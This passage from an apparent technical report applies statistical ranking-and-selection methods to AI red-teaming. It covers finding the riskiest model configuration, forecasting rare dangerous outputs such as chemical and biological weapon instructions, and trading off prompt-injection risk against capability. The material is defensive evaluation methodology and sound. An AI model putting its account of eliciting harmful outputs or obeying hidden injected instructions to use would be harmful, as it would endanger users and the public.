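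They therefore assume that the scores follow a known type of distribution with unknown parameters. For exponential scores, the candidate with the highest mean also has the highest chance of exceeding any threshold, so every run helps to rank the tails. Suppose two candidates have exponential scores with means of 3 and 2. To keep the chance of choosing the wrong candidate to 5%, counting scores above 11 takes about 160 runs per candidate, and counting scores above 20 takes about 2,000. Comparing the means takes about 35 runs per candidate, however high the threshold.

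Ahn and Kim find similar substitutes for many other distributions, including the normal, lognormal, Pareto and Weibull. But the assumed type of distribution may be wrong. If a model normally refuses but occasionally gives a complete set of dangerous instructions, its refusals may provide no information about how often it does so. A curve fitted to the erratic model's many zeros and few scores of 100 could be badly wrong about the tail.

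### Selecting by CVaR

The simplest approach is to run an elimination procedure with CVaR estimates in place of averages, but its early phases need far more runs than they would with averages. On the developer's schedule for Successive Rejects, the first candidate is eliminated after each candidate has had 112 runs. At that point, there is a 32% chance that the erratic model has produced no harmful answer, so it could be eliminated first. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019) studied CVaR selection with a fixed budget, and Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2021) studied it with fixed precision.

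If all scores lie between 0 and b, a guarantee follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of n scores is likely to be from the true one. If the two differ by at most ε at every score, the CVaR estimate is wrong by at most bε/τ. It is therefore enough to give every candidate

(2b²/(τ²δ²))·ln(k/α)

runs and name the one with the highest estimate. The chance of a wrong selection is then at most α whenever the riskiest candidate's CVaR leads by at least δ.

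For five candidates with scores from 0 to 100, a lead of 20 points in the worst 5% and an error of 5%, the formula gives about 92,000 runs each, which is very cautious. Bechhofer's formula with the largest possible large-sample variance gives about 4,400 runs each. For a lead of 20 points in the mean, Bechhofer's formula gives about 60.

A team willing to accept a group of candidates could use the method in *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (Zhao and Eckman, 2026). The method keeps every candidate that could still be the riskiest, given the uncertainty in the estimates. It works for quantiles, tail probabilities and CVaR if the team can calculate valid confidence regions for them.

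### Why heavy tails slow the fall in error

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a score above x falls only slowly as x gets large. In a common kind, that chance is roughly proportional to x^(−ν). With ν = 3, doubling x cuts it to about an eighth.

When tails are light, an average over many runs is badly wrong only if many runs err in the same direction, which is exponentially unlikely. A single enormous score can cause the same error if the tails are heavy. To shift an average of n runs by a fixed amount, that score must be roughly proportional to n. Any one run produces such a score with probability about n^(−ν), so the chance that at least one of the n runs does is about n^(−(ν − 1)).

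Broadie, Han and Zeevi (2007), in *Implications of Heavy Tails on Simulation-Based Ordinal Optimization*, prove that when scores have heavy tails in both directions, the error of selection by the mean falls only as a power of the budget. The candidate with the heaviest tail determines the power. If its ν is 3, doubling the budget divides the error by about four. The power is the same for any fixed division of the runs that gives every candidate a share. In their tests with two candidates, the error eventually fell at the same rate for all the divisions they tried, from 10:90 to 90:10. The division can still change the error by a constant factor.

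They also tested sequential OCBA on five heavy-tailed candidates and concluded that it was not very well suited to them. A longer first stage did little to make the error fall faster. A rule that gave more runs to the candidate with the heaviest tail beat an even split in one test, but it required knowing the tail exponents and was sensitive to the length of the first stage.

Harm scores usually cannot fall below zero, so no single run can make the riskiest candidate look much safer than it is. The more likely mistake is that a candidate with a lower mean gets one extremely high score and is ranked riskiest. An evaluator can check whether that ranking depends on a single run, but a real tail risk may also first appear as a single extreme score.

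Selection by quantile avoids this problem because an enormous score counts as just one more score above the quantile. The decay rate that Shin and colleagues derived therefore holds however heavy the tails are. Their tests included distributions with tails so heavy that the mean does not exist. Selection by CVaR still has the problem because CVaR averages the extreme scores.

### Why some restriction on the scores is unavoidable

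Glynn and Juneja showed that unbounded scores rule out a general guarantee, because a change too rare to notice can greatly change a mean. Suppose a candidate has a mean score of 1, and we change one run in a million to a score of ten million. Its mean rises to about 11, but 10,000 runs would miss the change 99% of the time. However many runs we do, we can make the change so rare that they will probably miss it, and the score so high that the mean still rises as much. The effect on CVaR is even larger, because CVaR averages over only a fraction τ of outcomes.

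*Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions* (Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn, 2019) makes this argument in terms of the evidence from each run. To keep the chance of choosing the wrong candidate below α, a procedure must run each candidate other than the riskiest at least ln(1/(2.4α))/KL times on average. KL is the average evidence per run against a hypothetical version of that candidate that would be the riskiest. If scores have no upper limit, there are such versions with KL arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite number of runs is enough.

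Glynn and Juneja extend the result to quantiles, which can be hard to compare even when scores are bounded. Suppose the erratic model scores 100 on either 0.99% or 1.01% of runs. Its 99% quantile is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the steady model has the higher quantile in the first case and the lower in the second. By the same formula, any procedure that keeps the error to 5% in both cases needs about a million runs of the erratic model on average. The CVaR over the worst 1% changes only from 99 to 100. Selecting by quantile therefore requires enough scores near the quantile, while selecting by CVaR requires a limit on how extreme the scores can be.

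Any fixed grading scale limits the scores enough for a guarantee. For means, a weaker restriction also works, such as a known upper limit c on the average squared score. For scores that are never negative, Glynn and Juneja then replace every score above c/(2δ) with that value, which lowers any candidate's mean by at most δ/2. If the riskiest candidate leads by at least δ, a guarantee takes

(2c²/δ⁴)·ln((k − 1)/α)

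runs per candidate. For five candidates with c = 100, δ = 2 and an error of 5%, the evaluator would cap scores at 25 and give each candidate 5,478 runs.

Agrawal and colleagues use the same kind of restriction in a sequential procedure. As the permitted error shrinks, its average number of runs matches the lowest possible for any procedure with that guarantee. It resembles Track-and-Stop, but measures evidence against every distribution that satisfies the restriction instead of assuming a particular type of distribution. No amount of testing can confirm that the restriction holds, because scores extreme enough to violate it may be too rare to appear in the runs. The team has to justify it from knowledge of the model and the scoring.

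### Forecasting rare behaviour from the largest probabilities

A developer may need to know about behaviour too rare to appear in any affordable test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast it by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour. A query that produces ten refusals in a row may still have an elicitation probability of 1%. The method looks for the highest probability likely to occur among n queries in use, based on a much smaller number m in testing:

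1. Estimate the elicitation probability q of each of the m queries, and convert it to a score of −ln(−ln q).
2. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, and convert the resulting score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The line means that −ln q for the top query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for 10,000 queries, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million.

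Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several older Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a distribution to all the queries.

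Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model. Checking whether generated answers contain useful instructions takes repeated runs. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 answers per query, and their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. At 100 answers each, 1,000 queries take 100,000 runs per candidate, far more than the developer can run. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by dropping queries that are unlikely to have the highest probabilities, but choosing which to drop is itself a selection problem.

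They also used the forecasts to choose between two candidates. A tester wanted the query most likely to elicit a harmful answer, and could generate queries with either Claude 3.5 Haiku or the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After seeing 100 to 1,000 queries from each, the tester had to decide which model would produce the more dangerous top query for the same computing cost, such as 50,000 more queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet.

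Across 223 settings, the forecast identified the better generator 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that was better more often. When the true top probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. Many of the other mistakes mattered little because the two generators did about equally well, but a 21% error rate on large differences is still high for a safety decision.

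The forecasts rely on only ten values, so an unusual test set can skew them, and they include no measure of uncertainty. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, with test queries drawn from the same source as the later ones. An attacker who adapts to the model would send queries that differ from the test set. The method also treats each answer as either showing the behaviour or not, so a team that cares about severity would need a separate forecast for each level of harm.

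## What can be done with thousands of candidates?

The developer's five configurations differ only in their standing instructions and safety filters. A fuller search would also vary the model version, the tools, the type of attack and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Five versions, ten sets of instructions, ten sets of tools, five sampling settings and twenty types of attack make 50,000 candidates. Hong and colleagues describe a scheduling problem in which three components with 50 options each produce 125,000 candidates, and note that researchers typically applied the classical procedures to fewer than 500 candidates.

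### Why the classical procedures break down

With δ = 0.05 and a PCS of 95%, Bechhofer's formula requires 934 runs per candidate for five candidates and about 3,500 per candidate for 50,000. The total rises from 4,670 runs to about 177 million. Most of this increase comes from the number of candidates, but almost a factor of four arises because the riskiest one must be distinguished from 49,999 others instead of four. Kim–Nelson has the same weakness because it divides the permitted error among k − 1 comparisons. Both totals grow in proportion to k·log k.

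Comparing the candidates also takes a lot of computation. There are about 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 candidates, and a fully sequential elimination procedure may have to check every surviving pair after each round of runs. If one central processor does all the checking, the others sit idle. *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* estimates that with a million candidates and a thousand processors, this can easily waste thousands of processor-hours per round.

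Processors also have to wait for each other when some runs take longer than others. Using whichever scores arrive first avoids the wait but can bias the results. Suppose a refusal takes five seconds and a successful attack takes thirty. If the developer starts 100 runs together and looks at the scores after ten seconds, it will see only refusals. A valid procedure therefore fixes the number of runs in advance and uses the scores in the order the runs started.

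With 50,000 candidates, Successive Rejects would have 49,999 phases and Sequential Halving only 16 rounds. Jamieson and Talwalkar count k(k + 1)/2 lookups of a candidate's current result for Successive Rejects but only 2k + 1 for Sequential Halving, where k is the number of candidates.

### The good selection procedure

The good selection procedure, which Ni and colleagues published in 2017, spreads both the runs and the comparisons over many processors. A master processor coordinates the others, called workers.

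1. If the length of a run varies between candidates, give each candidate a few runs to estimate it, then discard their scores.
2. Divide the candidates among the workers. Each worker gives its candidates the same number of initial runs, calculates their sample variances and drops any candidate that is clearly behind another in its group.
3. Give the survivors more runs in batches, with larger batches for candidates whose scores vary more and smaller ones for candidates whose runs take longer. After each batch, every worker compares its candidates with each other and with the leaders of other groups, and again drops those that are clearly behind.
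4. After a set number of batches, calculate Rinott's sample size for each survivor. Carry out the remaining runs and name the candidate with the highest average.

With 100 workers, each one handles 500 candidates and about 125,000 pairs. Comparing those candidates with the leaders of the other 99 groups adds only about 50,000 comparisons per worker. It also makes a safe candidate less likely to survive just because the rest of its group is safe too.

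The guarantee divides the permitted error into two parts. The riskiest candidate survives the screening with probability at least 1 − α₁. If it survives, the final stage selects a candidate within δ of it with probability at least 1 − α₂. For independent, normally distributed scores, PGS is therefore at least 1 − α₁ − α₂, even if many candidates are nearly tied. The procedure does not allow candidates to share test items.

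Ni and colleagues tested it on a simulated production line, where each candidate was a way of dividing capacity among three stations. These results are for δ = 0.1 and a PGS of 95%, with one trial per problem.

| Candidates | Processors | Time | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,249 | 64 | 3.4 seconds | 570,000 |
| 57,624 | 64 | 60 seconds | 10 million |
| 1,016,127 | 1,024 | 260 seconds | 320 million |

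In the largest problem, 97 candidates were within δ of the best, so a PCS guarantee with an indifference zone would not have applied. A parallel elimination procedure without the final Rinott stage took 1,000 seconds and 430 million runs. But it was faster on the middle problem when δ was 0.01, taking 520 seconds against 720 with the Rinott stage, because that stage's sample size grows in proportion to 1/δ².

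These times depend on very short runs of about a third of a millisecond each. If each run of a language model took ten seconds and 1,024 could run at once, 320 million runs would take about 36 days. At one cent per run, they would cost $3.2 million. Comparing two averages takes almost no time next to a ten-second run, so an evaluator of language models gains much more from a procedure that needs fewer runs than from faster comparisons.

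### Knockout tournaments

Zhong and Hong (2022) reduced the number of runs with a procedure modelled on tennis tournaments, in which the champion doesn't have to play every other player. Hong and colleagues describe a parallel version:

1. Divide the candidates equally among the processors.
2. On each processor, group the candidates into pairs or slightly larger "matches". Use Kim–Nelson to pick the winner of each match, with a permitted error of α/2 in the first round, α/4 in the second, α/8 in the third, and so on.
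3. Keep only the winners, and repeat until each processor has one candidate left.
4. Compare these local winners with Rinott's procedure, using the next permitted error in the series, and name the one with the highest average.

The permitted errors add up to less than α, however many rounds there are. With matches between pairs, round r has about k/2ʳ matches, and each takes a number of runs roughly proportional to ln(2ʳ/α), which is ln(1/α) + r·ln 2. The number of matches halves each round while the cost of a match rises only slowly, so the total is roughly proportional to

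k·(ln(1/α) + 2·ln 2).

The term in brackets does not depend on k. Zhong and Hong proved that the total number of runs must grow at least as fast as k in any procedure with a PCS guarantee, since every candidate needs at least one run. Processors work independently until step 4. The candidates in a match can share test items.

A tournament can still eliminate the riskiest candidate and keep one that is almost as risky. If this happens in several rounds, the losses add up, so a PGS guarantee requires dividing the tolerance δ among the rounds. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) applies similar reasoning to staged elimination among versions of an AI agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. If every average in stage r is within εᵣ of the true mean, a candidate can only displace a better one when their true means differ by at most 2εᵣ. The final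 choice therefore falls short of the best candidate by at most the sum of 2εᵣ over the stages. With errors of at most 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 in three stages, the shortfall cannot exceed 0.14. The bound also holds if the test ends early, provided at least one stage is complete.

### Comparing candidates with a standard

Parallel adaptive survivor selection, by Pei, Nelson and Hunter, compares each candidate with a common standard and drops those that fall clearly below it, rather than trying to protect one particular candidate. The standard is based on the combined average of the surviving candidates, so it rises as the safer ones drop out. Each candidate needs only one comparison per round, and the workers have to share only the standard.

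The procedure controls the expected false elimination rate, which is the average share of good candidates that it wrongly drops. If 200 of the 50,000 configurations are good and the limit is 5%, the developer loses at most ten of them on average. This number doesn't depend on how many other configurations there are, so the permitted error doesn't have to shrink as k grows. But the riskiest configuration could be among those dropped, and limiting the average share lost does not by itself limit the chance of that. This kind of guarantee is therefore better suited to a team that wants to find and fix many dangerous configurations than to one that has to identify the worst.

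### When the budget grows only in proportion to k

The corresponding aim for a fixed budget is sample optimality. Li, Fan and Hong (2023), in *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection*, call a procedure sample optimal if, for some constant c, a total budget of c·k runs keeps PCS above a positive level as k grows without limit. They assume that the riskiest candidate's lead never falls below some fixed amount, which the evaluator doesn't have to know. An even split, OCBA and the divisions with the best decay rate are not sample optimal because they need a budget of order k·log k.

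Suppose one configuration has a true attack success rate of 0.55, all the others have 0.45, and the budget averages 100 runs per configuration. Under the normal approximation, splitting the runs evenly gives a PCS of about 12% with 1,000 configurations, 1.6% with 50,000 and 0.3% with a million. PCS falls because the riskiest configuration's true rate stays two standard errors above the others', while the highest observed rate among the others tends to rise as their number grows. With 49,999 others, that highest observed rate is usually more than four standard errors above their true rate.

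A tournament avoids this problem by making the riskiest candidate face only about log₂k opponents. Suppose each candidate gets 25 runs in round 1, and the number rises by half in every later round. Half the candidates drop out each time, so each round uses three quarters as many runs as the one before, and the total never exceeds 100 per original candidate. In this example, the riskiest candidate has a 76% chance of winning its first match, 81% for its second and 99.8% for its eighth. Its chance of winning the whole tournament is about 43% with either 1,000 or a million candidates.

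Hong, Jiang and Zhong (2022) developed a fixed-budget tournament of this kind and proved that it is sample optimal. According to *Review of Large-Scale Simulation Optimization* (2024), the tournament's parallel form has two phases, and in the first, each processor handles its own group, as in the fixed-precision tournament.

### Why greedy sampling works

Li and colleagues found that a much simpler, greedy procedure is also sample optimal. It gives every candidate one run, then gives each further run to whichever candidate currently has the highest average. They tried it on normal scores with a lead of 0.1 and a variance of 0.25, again with 100 runs per candidate on average. As k rose from 4 to 4,096, the PCS of OCBA fell towards zero, while that of the greedy procedure levelled off at around 25%.

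To see why, suppose that the true mean of the riskiest candidate, A, is already known. Any other candidate gets more runs only while its average is above A's mean. Once its average falls below that boundary, it never gets another run. The procedure therefore selects A if the budget is large enough for every rival to cross the boundary. For a normal rival that trails by x standard deviations, the average number of runs until it crosses is

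C(x) = exp(Σ Φ(−x√n)/n), with n running from 1 to infinity.

In the example, x is 0.2 and C(x) is about 4. Some rivals take much longer than others to cross, but with thousands of them the differences average out, so the total is close to 4k.

In practice A's average also fluctuates, so Li and colleagues use the lowest value it reaches as the boundary. If that value is above the rivals' true means by some margin, every rival's average eventually falls below it, and the total number of runs the rivals need is again proportional to k. If A's average ever drops below the rivals' means, A may never get another run. The chance that A's average never drops that low is 1/C(0.2), or about 25%. This is also the limit on PCS in this example when k is large, and a larger budget per candidate can't raise it.

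With success-or-failure scores, greedy sampling is even more vulnerable to an unlucky start than OCBA. Among thousands of candidates, configuration A would have a 70% chance of never getting a second run, because any configuration with one success will always have an average above zero.

The remedy is to give every candidate n₀ exploratory runs before the greedy phase, so that A's average is less likely to be far too low when that phase begins. PCS can then come as close to 1 as desired with a large enough budget per candidate. Li and colleagues prove that the number of greedy runs required per candidate falls exponentially in n₀. In tests with 8,192 candidates and an average of 200 runs each, using between 50% and 80% of the budget for exploration gave nearly the best PCS for every pattern of means. Using the whole budget for exploration, which splits the runs evenly among candidates, did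 much worse.

Li and colleagues also describe a version that first uses some runs to rank the candidates provisionally. It then divides them into groups, each twice as large as the group ranked above it. Every group gets the same total number of exploratory runs, so candidates near the top get many more each. The table shows results for a production-line problem with 41,624 candidates and an average of 100 runs each.

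| Procedure | PCS | PGS, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, even exploration | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Fixed-budget tournament | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Greedy, weighted exploration | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Sequential Halving | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Sequential Halving did best in all four problems of this kind, although only a modified version had been proved sample optimal. One reason may be that a candidate only has to finish in the top half of the field, which depends less on luck than beating a particular opponent. In the example with rates of 0.55 and 0.45, 25 runs each give the riskiest configuration a 76% chance of winning a match but an 84% chance of finishing in the top half. Sequential Halving is therefore a sensible default for a developer with tens of thousands of configurations.

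Near ties remain a difficulty. Li and colleagues prove that greedy sampling keeps PGS above zero if the number of good candidates stays bounded as k grows. In simulations, PGS also approached 1 when the number of good candidates grew in proportion to √k, but not when it grew in proportion to k. Proportional growth could easily happen with language models, since testing each configuration at five temperatures that make no difference to safety multiplies both k and the number of good candidates by five.

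### Screening to a short list

A team may prefer to reduce 50,000 configurations to a short list and then examine those more carefully. Boesel and colleagues (2003) extended Gupta's approach to unequal numbers of runs, but their procedure compares every pair of candidates. Zhao and Eckman's one-shot screening can avoid comparing every pair, and it works on scores the team has already collected. It can keep every candidate that could still be the riskiest, or the team can define an acceptable candidate differently, for example as one that exceeds a limit on several measures. A candidate stays on the list if it would be acceptable under at least one set of possible true values in the confidence region.

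In the simplest version, each candidate has its own confidence interval. The team finds the highest lower limit among all the candidates and drops every candidate whose upper limit is below it. The number of steps is proportional to k instead of k². Processors can split this work without keeping any extra candidates, because each processor only has to send the highest lower limit in its group.

The weaker form of the guarantee is that each acceptable candidate has a probability of at least 1 − α of being on the list. The stronger form is that all of them are on the list together with at least that probability. The two forms are the same if only the single riskiest candidate is acceptable.

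Separate intervals leave a longer list of candidates. With 100 runs each, a variance of 0.25 and an error of 5% split equally among 50,000 candidates, each limit lies about 4.75 standard errors from the average. A configuration drops out only if its observed rate is at least 0.48 below the leader's, whereas Gupta's rule would drop it at about 0.30 below. A team could use separate intervals, the faster method, to remove the obviously safe configurations and use pairwise comparisons only for the rest. Adaptive screening can shorten the list further by giving more runs to promising candidates, and Zhao and Eckman consider a version of survivor selection arguably the best adaptive procedure.

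### When there are too many candidates to run even once

None of these procedures can say anything about a configuration that has never had a run. If the developer can afford to test only m configurations and picks them at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the riskiest fraction q of the full set is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

The developer needs to sample 299 configurations at random for a 95% chance of including at least one of the riskiest 1%, whether the full set has 50,000 or 50 billion. For the riskiest 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

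The developer still has to find the riskiest configuration in the sample. Bechhofer's procedure with δ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error takes about 540 runs for each of the 299 configurations, or 162,000 in total. The configuration it selects then has, with at least 90% probability, a true rate no more than 0.1 below that of the riskiest 1%.

This guarantee concerns rank and does not limit how dangerous the untested configurations are. A sample of 299 has only a 0.6% chance of including the riskiest of 50,000 configurations. If the danger arises whenever a particular set of instructions is combined with a particular set of tools, 1% of the configurations have it, and the sample will probably include one. If it also requires a particular model version and type of attack, only five configurations have it, and the chance of including any of them is about 3%.

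A developer can do better if it knows something about how the settings affect risk. Even one run on each of the 50,000 configurations would give 5,000 runs for each set of instructions, enough to estimate its average effect to within about 0.014. If the effects of the settings roughly add up, these averages show where to look for the riskiest combination, but a danger that appears only in one rare combination would hardly change them. The procedures of Li and colleagues ignore such relationships between candidates. Plausible screening, proposed by Eckman and others in 2022, uses them to rule out candidates that were never run, but its conclusions are only as reliable as the assumed relationships.

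## How are candidates selected on risk and capability together?

The procedures so far rank candidates by a single score. A developer choosing a configuration to release also needs it to be useful, since one that refuses every request is safe but not useful. Suppose each run gives a configuration an office task with a malicious instruction hidden in one of the documents. The run produces two scores, each 0 or 1, for whether the configuration obeys the hidden instruction and whether it completes the task. The risk rates below are the same as before, and the capability rates are new.

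| Configuration | Risk | Capability | In the Pareto set? | Capability of at least 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 | no | no |
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.20 | 0.65 | no | yes |
| D | 0.12 | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.10 | 0.55 | yes | yes |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. D dominates C because it is both safer and more capable. The Pareto set contains every candidate that no other dominates, here B, D and E. A developer looking for a configuration to release can ignore A and C, but choosing among the other three requires deciding how much additional risk to accept for more capability.

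A safety team may instead need to find the riskiest configuration that the developer might release. If the developer will not release anything with a capability below 0.50, that configuration is B. A is riskier, but its capability is too low.

### Two ways to get the Pareto set wrong

*Bi-objective Ranking and Selection Using Stochastic Kriging* (Rojas Gonzalez, Branke and Van Nieuwenhuyse, 2022) describes two types of error that noisy scores can cause. An exclusion error leaves out a candidate that belongs in the Pareto set, and an inclusion error lets in a candidate that another one dominates.

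With 200 runs each, the most likely error in the example is to exclude E from the Pareto set. D is almost certain to look more capable than E, and it also has a 26% chance of looking safer, because their true risk rates differ by only 0.02. The most likely wrong inclusion is C, which has about a 14% chance of appearing in the set, usually because it looks more capable than D. Under the normal approximation, the developer would get the Pareto set wrong about 37% of the time. With the same runs, the developer would misidentify the riskiest of the five only about 13% of the time.

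Some of these errors matter more than others. Excluding E matters little, because E is only slightly safer than D and much less capable. Reducing the chance of that error to 5% would take about 1,320 runs each for D and E, which few developers would think worthwhile. The probability of getting the whole set right is therefore a strict target, and it has the same weakness as PCS when two configurations are nearly tied.

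### Multi-objective OCBA

Lee, Chew and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Objective Simulation Models*, extended OCBA to several scores. Yoon and Bekker (2017), in *Single- and Multi-Objective Ranking and Selection Procedures in Simulation*, call the result, MOCBA, extremely complicated and very difficult to apply, but say that people used it widely because there was virtually no alternative. In outline, it works like this:

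1. Give every candidate a few initial runs, and find the Pareto set of the observed averages.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the probability of each type of error.
3. Use these bounds to choose one type of error to reduce.
4. Divide the next batch of runs to make that bound as small as possible, then repeat from step 2.

In *Finding the non-dominated Pareto set for multi-objective simulation models*, Lee, Chew and colleagues (2010) also give each candidate an index of how non-dominated it is. MOCBA treats the scores as independent, so the chance that D appears to dominate E is the chance that D looks safer multiplied by the chance that it looks more capable. If MOCBA allocated the next runs to reduce exclusion errors in the example, most should go to D and E, because their comparison causes nearly all of those errors.

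M-MOBA, a simpler procedure by Branke and Zhang, assigns the whole next batch of runs to the candidate for which it is most likely to change the apparent Pareto set, because runs that leave the set unchanged have no immediate value. Suppose each candidate has had 200 runs, the observed rates equal the true ones, and the next batch has 100 runs. The chance of a change is about 7% if D gets the batch, 5% if E does, 0.5% if C does, and almost zero if A or B does, so D gets the runs. But the procedure considers only the next batch, so it can undervalue a candidate that would need several batches to change the set.

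### Decay rates and the SCORE allocations

The decay-rate approach of Glynn and Juneja also extends to two scores. In *SCORE Allocations for Bi-objective Ranking and Selection*, Feldman and Hunter (2018) derive how to divide the runs so that the probability of any error in the Pareto set falls fastest. As with one score, the most likely error determines how fast this probability falls.

Exclusion errors are easy to analyse because each one involves a pair of Pareto candidates. Inclusion errors are harder because C enters the Pareto set only if, for each Pareto candidate, it looks better on at least one score. Feldman and Hunter simplify this with "phantom" candidates, each of which combines the scores of two neighbours in the Pareto set. The phantom between D and B has B's risk of 0.25 and D's capability of 0.70. A candidate that is better than this phantom on both scores is safer than B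 and more capable than D, so neither of them dominates it. C is safer than the phantom, so it only has to look 0.05 more capable than it is to be included by mistake.

There is one phantom between each pair of neighbours and one at each end of the set, where a single score is enough. For normal scores that are independent of each other, a dominated candidate's distance from a phantom is

Σ shortfall²/(2σ²),

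where the sum covers only the scores on which the candidate is worse than the phantom, and σ² is the variance of that score. The smallest distance to any phantom is what Feldman and Hunter call the candidate's score. To avoid confusion with the result of a run, call it the margin here. The dominated candidates get runs in inverse proportion to their margins, much as OCBA gives runs in proportion to σ²/gap². C's margin is about 0.0055 and A's is about 0.095, so C gets about 17 times as many runs as A.

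This rule is an approximation for sets with many dominated candidates. In such sets, each Pareto candidate gets so many runs that its score is practically known, so the best division has to guard only against inclusion errors. The developer has three Pareto candidates out of five, so exclusion errors matter too. The SCORE procedure allows for them when it calculates the Pareto candidates' shares. The exact division with the best decay rate would give about 46% of the runs to D, 42% to E and 10% to C. With 1,000 runs, B would get about 15 and A about 5, which is far too few at this budget. Most runs would go to measuring the unimportant difference in risk between D and E.

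Feldman and Hunter tested SCORE on ten random problems of each size, with five Pareto candidates in each. The table gives average decay rates per 1,000 runs, calculated from the true means, and the time needed to calculate the division of runs once.

| Candidates | Best possible rate | SCORE | Even split | Time, exact solution | Time, SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.50 | 5.25 | 1.34 | 0.07 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
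| 100 | 1.30 | 1.13 | 0.07 | 0.5 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.082 | 0.0009 | 18 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
| 10,000 | – | 0.011 | 0.00006 | over 6 hours | 0.9 seconds |

At these rates, with 1,000 candidates, cutting the error tenfold takes about 28,000 more runs under SCORE and about 2.6 million more under an even split.

The advantage was much smaller in tests where the procedures had to estimate the means as they ran. With 100 candidates and 10,000 repetitions, all the methods misclassified a similar share of candidates. MOCBA avoided exclusion errors particularly well but was less good at avoiding inclusion errors. These tests also used only normally distributed scores.

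Some procedures have a fixed-precision guarantee instead. Hong and colleagues describe one that uses an indifference zone and controls both types of error, and another, by Wang and Wan (2017), that needs no indifference zone. A team mainly worried about exclusion errors could also use Zhao and Eckman's screening method, which can return a list containing the whole Pareto set with a chosen probability.

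### The riskiest candidate above a capability floor

A team looking for the riskiest releasable configuration can misjudge risk or capability. With 200 runs each and a capability floor of 0.50, C has about a 12% chance of looking riskier than B. A has about an 8% chance of appearing to meet the floor, and when it does, it usually also looks riskier than B. Overall, the team picks the wrong configuration about 17% of the time.

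*Stochastically constrained ranking and selection via SCORE* (Pasupathy, Hunter and colleagues, 2015) presents an allocation for this kind of problem. A candidate's margin now depends on how wrong its results would have to be for it to appear both above the floor and riskier than B. A is already riskier than B, so the only error needed is for its capability to look 0.05 too high. If B's risk is practically known, A gets about one and a half times as many runs as C and 16 times as many as D. These runs check whether A is capable enough to count, whereas a single-score procedure would use them to check whether A is riskier than B.

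According to Zhao and Eckman, procedures with a guarantee typically first remove the candidates that clearly miss the floor and then apply an ordinary selection procedure to the rest. These procedures split the permitted error between the two stages. When a candidate's capability is almost exactly at the floor, telling whether it meets the floor is as hard as resolving a near tie in risk, so the team needs a tolerance around the floor, or it can examine both A and B.

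### When one run produces both scores

The risk and capability scores from a run may be correlated. A configuration that follows instructions closely may be more likely both to complete the task and to obey the hidden instruction. A lucky set of runs then makes it look both more capable and riskier than it is. This error is less likely to change the Pareto set than one that makes the configuration look more capable and less risky.

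Suppose one of two configurations is safer, the other is more capable, and each lead equals one standard error. If scores are normally distributed, the chance that one configuration wrongly appears to dominate the other is 27% when risk and capability are uncorrelated, but 12% when their correlation is 0.8. If one configuration really dominates the other by the same margins, the same increase in correlation raises the chance of missing this from 29% to 32%.

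Success-or-failure scores limit the benefit of accounting for the correlation because they limit how large it can be. With D's rates of 0.12 and 0.70, it can't exceed about 0.24. In Feldman and Hunter's tests, dividing the runs without considering the correlation gave an average decay rate 19% below the best possible with 20 candidates and 9% below it with 100. *Multi-objective Ranking and Selection* (Applegate, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) found that correlations from −0.4 to 0.8 had only a minor effect on the actual error in a test with 25 candidates and three scores.

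If the developer measures risk and capability in separate tests, the results are uncorrelated, and the developer can choose which score to estimate more precisely. Running more attacks on D and E, rather than more ordinary tasks, would help show which is safer. MOCBA and SCORE assume that every run produces all the scores, so they do not cover the choice of which test to run.

### Three or more objectives

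A team may want separate scores for cyberattacks, dangerous biology and manipulation, as well as capability. Each extra score gives a dominated candidate more ways to enter the Pareto set by mistake. To do so, it must appear to beat each Pareto candidate on at least one score. With d scores and p Pareto candidates, this can happen in dᵖ ways. For three scores and 30 candidates, ten of them in the Pareto set, Applegate and colleagues count over a million decay rates to calculate.

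They reduce this work with phantoms, although the phantoms give only an approximate decay rate when there are three or more scores. Ten Pareto candidates have 11 phantoms when there are two scores, but typically 21 when there are three and 90 when there are five. With 10,000 candidates, ten of them in the Pareto set, their procedure, MO-SCORE, took a median of 0.64 seconds to divide the runs among candidates for three scores and almost nine minutes for five. A version that treats the scores as independent took about a second for five.

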